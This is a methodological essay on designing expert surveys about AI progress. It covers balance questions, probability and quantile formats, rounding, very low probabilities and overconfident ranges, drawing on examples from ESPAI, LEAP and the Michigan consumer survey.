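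Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes research from the 1950s and early 1960s on whether people's verbal assessments of their future finances predicted what they later bought. The results were largely negative, and many economists concluded that all data on expectations were suspect. Manski thinks they went too far and blames the verbal questions instead. People interpret the same verbal answer quite differently, and a handful of options leaves out most of what respondents know about their own uncertainty. His example is a US census question that asks women whether they expect to have any more children and allows only "yes", "no" and "uncertain".

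A respondent who is uncertain about AI progress also has to guess which summary of her beliefs to report. Suppose she gives "faster" a 40% chance, "about the same" 35% and "slower" 25%. Her most likely outcome is "faster", but her median lies in the "about the same" range, because "slower" and "about the same" together make up 60%. Carlson and Parkin's method assumes that every respondent answers according to her average expectation, but the usual wording doesn't specify this. A designer who wants the median can ask whether the gain is as likely to be above a given figure as below it, though asking for the median itself would be almost as easy.

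### Asking about pace

Researchers who all expect improvement can still disagree about its speed, so a question about pace brings back the "slower" answers. The reference has to be on the form:

> Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027, do you expect it to rise faster (by more than 17 points), at about the same pace (by 11 to 17 points) or more slowly (by fewer than 11 points)?

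The numbers in brackets set d at 3 points for everyone, so the analyst no longer has to estimate it. But a respondent who expects 18 points and one who expects 40 still give the same answer, because the categories at the ends of the scale have no outer limit. The width of the middle range also affects the balance. Respondents A and B, who both have a median of 16, answered "faster" when the only choice was above or below 15, but here they would both answer "about the same" and the balance would be zero.

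In a repeated survey, updating the reference trend on the form can lower the balance even if nobody changes their mind. A respondent who always expects 12 points a year would have answered "faster" against the trend of about 8 points a year before April 2024, but would answer "about the same" against today's trend. It is safer to keep one reference for the whole series and, when it becomes badly outdated, to ask about both the old and the new one for a few rounds.

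One ESPAI question about the pace of progress leaves both the period and the meaning of "progress" up to the respondent. Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether progress had been faster in the second half of that time than in the first. Most said it had. The median time in the area was five years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2018 to early 2021 with the following two and a half years. Someone with twenty years in computer vision was comparing one decade with the next, while a recent graduate might have been comparing two single years of work on language models. Respondents could also count different things as progress, such as benchmark scores, new ideas or useful products.

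The result is reasonable evidence that researchers felt their fields speeding up, but it doesn't establish by how much, and it is hard to compare with other measurements. Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, several months after these respondents answered. Both findings may be right, since the ECI tracks the best general models and the respondents were describing dozens of separate areas. Recent advances may also have come to mind more easily than older ones, which could make progress seem to accelerate.

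Analysts can also use questions about the past to interpret answers about the future, because they already know what happened. Economists who work with business surveys compare the shares of firms that reported a rise or a fall with official growth figures, estimate how much growth each answer represents, and apply those estimates to the firms' expectations. An AI survey could ask respondents to classify the last 12 months as faster, slower or about the same. If most call a year with a gain of 15 points "much faster", readers can discount the same words when they refer to next year.

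### Shares mistaken for probabilities

It is easy to mistake the percentage of respondents who choose an answer for the probability that the answer is right. If 100 respondents all think there is a 60% chance that progress will speed up, and they have to pick one answer, 100% of them will pick "faster". For less likely outcomes, the percentage understates the probability. If all of them give a 30% chance to much faster progress but think another outcome is more likely, nobody picks it, and the results show 0% for the outcome that a planner most needs to know about.

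A simple model shows how far apart the two figures can be. Suppose that respondents' medians follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that each respondent's own forecast is a normal curve with standard deviation σ around his or her median. For a gain of t points:

share of respondents whose median is above t = Φ((m − t) / s)

average probability of a gain above t = Φ((m − t) / √(s² + σ²))

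The average probability that respondents give to a gain above the trend is always closer to 50% than the share of respondents who expect one. If 90% expect such a gain, the average probability is 82% when each respondent's uncertainty is as large as the disagreement between respondents, and 66% when it is three times as large.

The results of an October 2026 survey are easy to misread as probabilities. From 1 to 9 October, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within the next two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, 66% of respondents thought AGI already exists or expected it within five years, but this does not mean that AGI has a 66% chance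 of arriving by then. Each respondent gave a single answer, and one who chose "three to five years" may have thought ten years almost as likely. Whether AGI exists today is hardly a matter of chance, and the 23 respondents who said it does mostly differ from their colleagues over what counts as AGI.

The survey also asked how plausible it is that a system capable of improving itself will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. A French report, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, opens by combining the first two groups and stating that nearly two-thirds of researchers find a major risk plausible. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a probability of about 64%. But Alliancy also reports that only a little over four in ten respondents put the chance of an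 AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Even if all of those people are among the 64%, about a fifth of respondents called a major risk within five years plausible but gave a catastrophe this century less than a 10% chance. The answers are consistent if a "major risk" is a danger that probably won't materialize, or if "somewhat plausible" can mean a probability of 3%.

A survey that collects probabilities can still cause confusion if it reports the share of respondents whose answers meet some threshold. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction. The median probability was 5% and the mean was 9%. All three figures correctly summarize the same answers, but 38% is the most likely to end up in a headline. Grace and colleagues rightly report them together. Designers can avoid most of the problem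 by letting each respondent divide 100% among the possible answers, as LEAP does in a question about scenarios.

Answers such as "about the same" need particular care. Nerlove's *Expectations, Plans, and Realizations in Theory and Practice* (1983) compared what French and German firms expected with what they later reported. More firms expected no change than experienced it. These firms were not necessarily poor forecasters. A firm that thinks good and bad surprises are equally likely will sensibly answer "no change", even though it will usually have a surprise of one kind or the other. Similarly, even if 70% of AI researchers expect progress to continue at about the same pace, that outcome may be quite unlikely.

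### One-sided wording

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which researchers call agreement bias. Suppose 20% of respondents would agree both that AI progress will speed up and that it will slow down, and the other 80% are evenly split between the two views. If the survey asks whether they agree that progress will speed up, the 20% and half of the others will agree, for a total of 60%. If it asks whether they agree that progress will slow down, 60% will also agree. Agreement exceeds disagreement by 20 percentage points in both cases, so the wording alone determines whether the experts appear to expect a speedup or a slowdown.

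A question such as "Will AI progress accelerate next year?" has another problem, because "no" can mean either an unchanged pace or a slower one, so an analyst cannot calculate a balance from the answers. Question writers can fix both problems by naming every direction in the question, as the Michigan survey does, and reversing the order for half the respondents.

The text surrounding a question can be one-sided too. One ESPAI question presents an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, then asks how likely the argument is to be broadly correct, without presenting a counterargument. The median answer was in the 41–60% range in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This stability is weak evidence that the wording is neutral, because a constant bias could also produce stable answers. A second version that included the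 best-known objection would show how much the presentation affects answers.

Slanted questions may also affect who takes part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to answer because he thought many were asked from an existential-risk perspective. This is weak evidence, since it is a single refusal and he objected to the questions about risk rather than those about pace. But only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so such an effect could be large. If a population is evenly divided between "faster" and "slower", and 20% of the people who would answer "faster" respond but only 10% of the others do, the overall response rate is 15% and the balance among respondents is +33.

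### Where a balance question is the right choice

Balance questions suit short, frequent surveys meant to detect when opinion changes direction. If the threshold d and the spread of opinion stay roughly constant, the balance rises whenever the average expectation rises, though the size of the change is hard to interpret. Respondents can answer in a few seconds every month, whereas few would complete a monthly form that asks for three quantiles. Reluctance to use numbers is a weaker reason to choose this format. Manski cites experiments in which most people preferred to express their beliefs in words, but virtually all were willing to give numbers when the situation called for it.

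The sample has to be large enough for the changes to mean something. With U and D for the shares answering "faster" and "slower", written as fractions, and n for the number of respondents:

standard error of the balance = 100 × √((U + D − (U − D)²) / n)

If 103 people split 60/30/10 across the three answers, the net balance (60 minus 10) has a standard error of 6.6 points. The balances from two such surveys of separate samples would have to differ by more than about 18 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. Detecting a change of 10 points takes about 350 respondents in each survey. Surveying the same people again reduces the noise, because their opinions usually change less than the make-up of a fresh sample does.

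The Michigan survey, which interviews about 500 people a month, shows that a frequent series can pick up rapid changes in opinion and that vague wording can distort it. Between March and May 2003, the balance on whether the country would have good or bad times financially rose from −34.5 to +18.4, far more than sampling error could produce. Over the 12 months that Dominitz and Manski studied, the balance on a similar question, whether business conditions would be better or worse than now, moved only between +2.8 and +32.2. About 9% of people gave no answer to the question about good and bad times, compared with 2% for the one about better and worse conditions. Dominitz and Manski suspect that the ambiguity of "good" and "bad" explains most of the difference in volatility. Answers to a question about whether AI is in a period of strong progress would probably swing in the same way with the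 month's news, while answers about its pace against a stated trend should be steadier.

Dominitz and Manski also criticize adding balances from unrelated questions into one index, because the index's size has no clear meaning and even its direction is unclear when the components move in opposite directions. An AI survey would do better to publish separate series for, say, capabilities and adoption. A survey that publishes balances can also ask for numbers. In June 2002 the Michigan survey added questions about the "percent chance" of events such as a rise in income and kept its old verbal questions. An AI survey could ask about direction every month and about sizes and probabilities twice a year, which would also show whether respondents' idea of "faster" had changed in between.

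Published results should include the share for each answer, because very different sets of answers can have the same balance (the share choosing faster minus the share choosing slower). When Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38.4% chose somewhat or much faster than the current speed, 34.7% chose somewhat or much slower, and 26.9% chose the current speed. The balance was about +4. It would also be +4 if 4% had chosen faster and 96% the current speed.

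## Asking for the probability of a stated gain

A respondent who answers "faster" has compared her forecast with a reference pace. In the fixed-threshold format, the survey also states a value, but the respondent answers with a probability:

> What is the probability that the highest ECI score will rise by at least 20 points between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027?

The invented respondents A and B, who both answered "faster" when the reference was 15 points, would now answer 26% and 0.5%.

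The fixed-years format does the same for milestones. The survey states a date and the respondent gives the probability that the milestone arrives by then. Half of the respondents in the 2023 ESPAI answered in this format, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published their raw answers. For HLMI the median respondent gave 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Opinions varied enormously, with the middle 70% of answers for 40 years running from 10% to 95%. (The other half of the sample gave years for stated probabilities and mostly expected the milestones sooner.)

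### Four thresholds

A single threshold gives one point on a respondent's cumulative distribution, so it makes sense to ask about several. With the normal curves from the original example, A and B would give these answers:

| Gain over 12 months | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 points | 83% | over 99.9% |
| At least 15 points | 56% | 74% |
| At least 20 points | 26% | 0.5% |
| At least 30 points | 1.2% | practically 0% |

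Subtracting each answer from 100% gives the probability that the gain is below that threshold. For A these probabilities are 17%, 44%, 74% and 98.8%, which are four points on A's cumulative distribution. The difference between two neighbouring answers is the probability that the gain falls between their thresholds, so A assigns a 30% probability to a gain of at least 15 but less than 20 points.

An analyst with only the four answers must guess the shape of the curve between them. Joining A's points with straight lines, starting from a gain of zero, gives the correct median of 16.0 and an 80% range of 5.9 to 26.5, somewhat wider than A's true range of 8 to 24. The same method gives B a range of 11.9 to 19.4, nearly twice as wide as the true range of 14 to 18, because thresholds 5 points apart are too coarse for someone who puts most of the probability within a 4-point range. An online form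 can add a question between the two thresholds where a respondent's answers drop most steeply. B's answers drop from 74% at 15 points to 0.5% at 20, so the form would ask about a gain of 17.5 points. B would answer 17%, which would lower the estimated upper end of the range from 19.4 to 18.5.

### Answers that cannot all be right

Every gain of 20 points or more is also a gain of at least 15, so the probabilities can never rise as the thresholds get higher. Suppose an invented respondent C answers 20%, 45%, 25% and 10%. The second answer is higher than the first, and the form should respond at once:

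> You gave a 20% chance to a gain of at least 10 points and a 45% chance to a gain of at least 15 points. A gain of 15 points or more is also a gain of at least 10, so the first probability cannot be lower than the second. Please change one or both answers.

C's four answers add up to 100%, which suggests that C overlooked "at least" and divided the probability among four ranges. If C meant 10 to 15 points, 15 to 20, 20 to 30 and more than 30, the correct entries are 100%, 80%, 35% and 10%. The survey team shouldn't make this correction on C's behalf, since C may have mistyped the first number. The team should keep the original answers as well as the corrected ones, because the share of people who fail the check is a good measure of how many misunderstood the question.

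Some implausible answers break no rule. For example, a respondent who enters 50% four times leaves no probability for a gain between 10 and 30 points, where most forecasts would lie. A contributor to the forum thread *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests telling respondents what their answers imply and letting them change those answers. In the contributor's example, someone who puts the existential risk from biology at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% is told that natural pandemics then account for 80% of the biological risk. The ECI form could similarly display the message "Your answers leave no chance of a gain between 10 and 30 points. Is that what you think?"

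### Fifty per cent and other round numbers

A respondent who gives four answers of 50% probably has no idea. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, investigated surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, in which suspiciously many people had answered 50%. Their two studies suggest that the cause was the open-ended format, where respondents write in any number. Some people think "fifty-fifty" when they don't know, and write down 50. The excess vanished when respondents used a scale with explicit options.

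Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" distort the results most at the highest threshold. If 20 of 100 respondents enter 50% for a gain of at least 30 points because they don't know, and the other 80 average 2%, the overall mean is 11.6%. The median would hardly change. These answers are harder to identify near the recent trend of 14 points, because 50% is a sensible forecast for a gain of at least 15.

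Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, propose redistributing the excess 50% answers. Any such correction has to assume what the people who gave them would otherwise have said, so I don't expect it to recover much about individual respondents' views. A follow-up question is safer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. An AI survey could ask this follow-up after every probability, since respondents would soon learn to enter 49 or 51 if it appeared only after an answer of 50%.

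People also round the probabilities they report. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that when participants in the US Health and Retirement Study stated the percent chance of future events, their answers clustered at multiples of 10 and 5. If someone rounds to the nearest 10, an answer of 30% can mean anything from 25% to 35%. That seldom matters in the middle of the scale, but A's 1.2% for a gain of at least 30 points could become 0% or 5%. Rounding up to 5% would make a safeguard against such a gain look about four times as valuable as it is, and rounding down to 0% would make it look worthless.

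In the final version of the study, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) report that about half of the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, while only about 5% did the reverse. Individual rounding habits were also fairly stable between 2002 and 2014. In a repeated survey such as LEAP, an analyst could therefore use all of a person's answers to judge whether 30% means 25–35% or something more exact.

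According to Adamczewski's figures, at least half of the ESPAI respondents who were asked in the fixed-years format gave FAOL a 0% probability within 10 years, although the mean was 6%. Some may have considered it impossible, but others probably rounded down, and the data don't show whether they rounded from 0.4% or from one in a million.

### Thresholds as hints

A list of thresholds gives respondents an idea of what the designer considers plausible. Someone who knows little about the ECI may assume that the middle of the list, 15 to 20 points, is normal and arrange her answers around it.

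LEAP has faced a similar complaint about a question with three scenarios for 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the "slow" scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Its author worries that having this as the lowest option may have pulled respondents towards fast progress. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that respondents chose the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critic is right that results from one version of a question cannot show how much its options influenced the answers. Measuring how much the thresholds of 10, 15, 20 and 30 affect forecasts of the ECI would likewise require trying a different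 set on part of the sample.

In the meantime, the designer can at least balance the list. Three of the four thresholds are above the recent trend of 14 points. Adding one at 5 points would put two below the trend. The designer could also add a note that the list is not a forecast.

The layout can influence answers too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that, in one project, marking all the probabilities for one variable on the same horizontal line seemed to bias medical experts towards marks that looked well spaced. Four sliders on a shared scale might get answers of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for much the same reason, so a separate box for each number is preferable.

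### Why not use words?

Answers would be harder to interpret if the form used "likely" and "unlikely" instead of numbers, although the form would be friendlier. Organisations that rely on expert judgement often try to fix this by publishing a scheme that assigns a range of percentages to each term. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how closely 1,202 people's interpretations agreed with such a scheme. People agreed with it more closely, and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones, when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw only words.

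The meaning of a word also depends on the subject. People may call a 10% chance of rain unlikely but hesitate to say the same of a 10% chance of disaster. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan called herself an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, then put the probability at about 15%. A survey that recorded only "optimistic" would have grouped her with people who put the chance at one in a million.

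### Very small probabilities

Asking for numbers also causes a problem when probabilities are very low. Respondents who think in whole percentages have no answer between 0% and 1%, a range that includes odds as different as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute happened to find that question format had a very large effect on answers while running a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the main tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued for four months without either side changing the other's mind much. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters'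 medians were 1% and 0.38%, and the experts' were 6% and 3%.

The institute then surveyed people from the same public sample again, using a different answer format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1-in-X chance" for each risk. The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

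The first figure is 750,000 times lower than the original 5%, and the second is 600,000 times lower than 2%. The examples contained no information about AI, so participants had little reason to change their minds about it. At least one of the two sets of answers must be a very poor measure of what they believed.

Karger suspects that the percentages were too high, because people who give a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. Few events in daily life are that rare. If he is right, the reference events corrected an error. To show how they might do this, he asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger believed to be correct. The comparison raised her estimate, so reference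 events don't always push people towards smaller numbers. But this is one person's guess, and Karger did not claim to know whether such comparisons help on average.

Another result suggests that the list acted as an anchor. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several participants gave the lowest probability still on it. Karger suggests that they may have had a poor sense of small numbers, or may have used the lowest available number to say that the risk was very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 10 million" is a verbal answer expressed as a number, and "2%" on the original form may have been one too.

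The experiment can't separate the effect of the reference events from that of the 1-in-X format, because both changed at once. The format alone could have had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more alarming than one of "5%". Someone who picks a number to match a feeling of risk would then write a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format. It is hard to believe that this accounts for a factor of 750,000, but testing it would require a larger experiment. Two randomly assigned groups would answer in percentages and two in the 1-in-X format, with one group in each pair seeing the reference events. Ideally, a fifth group would see a different list of events.

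By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. They should be harder to sway, since many experts had settled views on these risks and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But an effect a thousand times weaker would still reduce 5% to less than 0.01%. In reply to the criticism of LEAP, the report author treated the experiment as evidence of a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from the general influence of question wording. I think that is mostly fair. Nothing in the experiment suggests that A's 56% for a gain of at least 15 points would fall sharply on a different form, but A's 1.2% for at least 30 points could well change.

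Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequencies they know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on this. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up. Extinction risks have no known frequency to check answers against. Waiting for outcomes would not help much with events this rare, because forecasts of 1% and one in a million both look right when nothing happens.

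### Asking about very large capability gains

A gain of 30 ECI points in a year would be more than twice the recent trend and larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29 months. These comparisons give respondents a better basis for an estimate than they have for extinction, but the probability may still be small enough that the question's format affects their answers. The survey should still ask for this probability directly rather than estimate it from the tail of a fitted curve.

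The form could ask for percentages at every threshold, allow decimals, and show a second question whenever an answer is below 5%. The forum contributor who proposed showing people the implications of their answers also suggests asking for the order of magnitude first:

> You gave a probability below 5%. Is it between 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or lower?

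The respondent then enters an exact figure, and the form displays it as both a frequency and a percentage, such as "1 in 80, or 1.25%". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using both formats to present risks to the public, and showing both here should also help respondents catch mistakes.

If the designer includes reference events, coin tosses and dice rolls are better than deaths. Two sixes in a row have a probability of 1 in 36, three sixes 1 in 216, ten heads 1 in 1,024 and twenty heads about 1 in a million. The list should extend well below the answers the designer expects, so that respondents are less tempted to choose the last entry just to mean "very unlikely". Asking respondents to imagine a thousand possible versions of next year is less promising. The medical experts in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* had great trouble picturing even a hundred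 patients with a rare cancer and particular characteristics.

Only a random half of the sample should see the reference events. If the median for a 30-point gain is 1% in one half and 1 in 10,000 in the other, the results show that respondents think the gain very unlikely, and the published report should give both medians rather than an average. Published tables should also use a common denominator. A's chance of a gain of at least 30 points is about 12 in 1,000, and B's chance of at least 20 is about 5 in 1,000. If these are written as 1 in 80 and 1 in 190, the smaller chance has the larger number, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the larger chance.

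The smallest probability the scale should include depends on the decision. If the worst plausible loss is 100 times the cost of a safeguard, a planner needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1%, but not whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

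## Asking for the size of the gain at a stated probability

The fixed-probabilities format removes the list of thresholds, which was too coarse for B and might have influenced other respondents. The survey states the probabilities and the respondent gives the corresponding gains, which are quantiles of her forecast.

Most people have never had to state a quantile. When they try, they tend to put the outer quantiles too close together, which makes their forecasts look more certain than their knowledge justifies.

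### Wording the question

The form can do without the word "quantile":

> By how many points will the highest ECI score rise between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027? Please give three numbers.
>
> **Low:** There is a 1 in 10 chance that the gain will be this small or smaller.
>
> **High:** There is a 1 in 10 chance that the gain will be larger than this.
>
> **Middle:** The gain is as likely to be above this number as below it.
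>
> If you answered ten questions like this one, you should expect about one outcome below your low number and about one above your high number, so these are not the smallest and largest gains you can imagine.

| Invented respondent | Low (10%) | Middle (50%) | High (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| B | 14 | 16 | 18 |

The question describes each tail as a 1 in 10 chance, so the high number is the gain the best model has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. This avoids "90%", which is easy to misread. If a form asks for "the gain at 90%", some respondents will think of the gain they are 90% sure the best model will reach, which for A is the low number, 8 points.

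LEAP gives panellists an explanation of quantiles alongside each question's background information, historical data and resolution criteria (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panellists type their numbers or drag points on a chart. The software rejects answers in which a higher probability comes with a lower value. The team also corrects impossible answers, for example by raising any forecast of the record FrontierMath score that is below the existing record. Together, these checks affected less than 1% of forecasts.

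That is reassuring about typing errors, but a respondent who enters the smallest and largest gains she can imagine will pass every check. The form can catch some of these misunderstandings by restating the answers. Respondent A would see, "You think there is an 80% chance that the gain will be between 8 and 24 points, and a 1 in 10 chance that it will be more than 24. Is that right?"

### Which probabilities to ask for

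LEAP typically asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. For A these would be 11.8, 16 and 20.2 points, and for B they would be 14.9, 16 and 17.1. The respondent thinks the outcome is as likely to fall between the outer two, the quartiles, as outside them.

Quartiles are easier to judge than the 10% and 90% quantiles, because a respondent can find them by comparing equally likely outcomes. For example, a respondent whose median is 16 can suppose that the gain is below 16 and look for the number it is then equally likely to fall above or below. That number is her lower quartile. For the 10% quantile, she needs a comparison from outside the question, such as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. People may also be better calibrated nearer the middle. Budescu and Du (2007) found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide.

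The drawback of quartiles is that they reveal little about large gains. Suppose an analyst has only A's quartiles. A normal curve through them gives a 1.2% chance of a gain of at least 30 points. A curve with the same quartiles but heavier tails (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom) gives 4.2%. If the analyst has A's 10% and 90% quantiles instead, the two results are only a little closer, at 1.2% and 3.2%. Murphy and colleagues, who fit curves to LEAP's quartiles, warn that their results may be less reliable below the 25% quantile and above the 75%.

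Asking for five quantiles (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%) is unlikely to show which curve fits A's forecast. With A's quartiles, the 90% quantile is 24 points on the normal curve and 25 on the heavy-tailed one, and few people can judge their own uncertainty to within a point. Five quantiles are more useful when a forecast is lopsided, or when it has two separate peaks because the respondent thinks progress will either continue at the present pace or double.

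They also take longer. A LEAP survey has five or six questions, many of which cover two or three dates, and the team expects it to take experts 30 to 40 minutes. A question with three dates requires nine numbers if it asks for three quantiles and fifteen if it asks for five.

The ECI question can reasonably ask for the gain at 10%, 50% and 90%, because the readers who most need the survey are planning for unusually large gains. A separate question can ask for the probability of a gain of at least 30 points. When the outcome is a date and an early arrival matters most, the designer can also ask for the date at a lower probability, such as 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports both a 5% date and a median date for when three companies with at most five employees each reach a value of $10 billion. The median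 forecaster gave a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy use the term overprecision for excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs. In a typical study, researchers ask participants for a number they don't know exactly, such as the length of the Nile, and for a range they are 90% sure contains it. Fewer than half of the ranges contain the right answer.

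Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for interval estimates about both the industry and the university, so that each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often as the novices' ranges did, and experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An AI researcher may therefore give a more accurate median than an outsider and still underestimate how far the outcome could lie from it.

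The wording of the question greatly affects how often a range contains the truth. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. Some participants gave a low and a high number together, so that they were 80% sure the answer lay between them. Others answered two separate questions, giving one number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. Logically, both methods ask for the same range, but according to an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57% of the time.

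An analyst can use a hit rate to estimate how wide the ranges should have been. If the ranges are centred correctly and the errors follow a normal curve, 80% ranges that contain the truth only 39% of the time should be about 2.5 times as wide, and those that contain it 57% of the time should be about 1.6 times as wide. If B's range of 14 to 18 points were as overprecise as the single ranges in that study, it should run from 11 to 21, and B's chance of a gain of 20 points or more would be about 15%, not 0.5%. An analyst shouldn't correct B's answers this way without evidence about B, but the example shows how much a very small probability can change when the range it comes from is widened.

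Soll and Klayman suggest that separate questions work better because they lead people to search for more evidence. Respondents think about what could speed progress up when giving a high number and what could slow it down when giving a low one. If they give both at once, they may just add a margin on each side of one estimate. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a similar comparison by Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in which one group gave a range and two other groups each gave only one bound. A survey can put the low and high numbers on separate screens and ask for a short reason for each.

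Mandelkern argues that these studies overstate how overconfident people are. On this view, a range is a guess, and a good guess has to be informative as well as accurate. "Between 0 and 100 points" would almost certainly be a correct answer to a question about the ECI, but a useless one. People also look much better calibrated when researchers ask how confident they are in answers they have already given, although they still tend to overestimate themselves on hard questions and underestimate themselves on easy ones. Even if Mandelkern is right about what the participants were trying to do, a planner who reads "80%" as a probability will still be misled, so the form should ask for probabilities in a way that discourages experts from narrowing their ranges to be more informative.

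### Judging a range instead of producing one

People often recognise that their own ranges are too narrow. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* summarises another experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen, in which participants gave ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing a quantity, such as the population of Spain. When the researchers then asked how often such ranges would contain the true value, the participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%.

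Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the quantity. They suggest that this happens because people recall a small sample of cases and treat it as representative. The share of a small sample that falls inside a given range varies but is right on average, whereas the sample's spread is usually too small because a few cases seldom include the extremes.

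A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a respondent remembers n comparable cases, and that the next case comes from the same distribution. The probability that it falls between the smallest and largest of the remembered cases is:

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

The full range of four remembered cases has a 60% chance of containing the next one. A respondent who recalls four past years of AI progress and gives their full range as "almost certain" will therefore be wrong two times in five, even if next year is no different in kind from the others. She would need nine cases for an 80% range. If she instead judges how likely next year's gain is to be between 10 and 20 points, she can count how many of the four past gains fell in that range. Her estimate may be much too high or too low, but this method doesn't bias it toward overconfidence.

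Winman and colleagues used this finding to build a remedy. A computer proposes a range, the respondent judges its probability, and the computer widens or narrows the range until her judgement matches the target. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes another program, which has people make a series of choices instead of estimating a range directly, then works out which values those choices have not ruled out. In four experiments, one of them on forecasting, it produced much less overconfidence than eight methods that asked for values directly. Both remedies need special software and take more of the respondent's time, which may be hard to justify in a survey with many questions.

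### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, proposed a method that needs only one extra question. The usual three-point question fixes a confidence level, such as 80%, and asks for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. The four-step question leaves the level open and asks for it at the end:

> 1. Realistically, what is the lowest the gain could be?
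> 2. Realistically, what is the highest the gain could be?
> 3. What is your best guess?
> 4. How confident are you, from 0% to 100%, that the gain will fall between your lowest and highest numbers?

The respondent produces a range in any way that comes naturally, then judges it as if someone else had proposed it.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the method in three small studies. In two, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious diseases. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies combined, the experts' 80% ranges contained the outcome 68.1% of the time. The experts were still overconfident by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3), much less than in earlier research.

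The direct comparison with the three-point question is less certain. In the second and third studies, which had 58 experts between them, the four-step question outperformed it by 0.61 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. These studies are still more relevant to an AI survey than questions about the Nile, because the participants were experts making predictions in their own fields.

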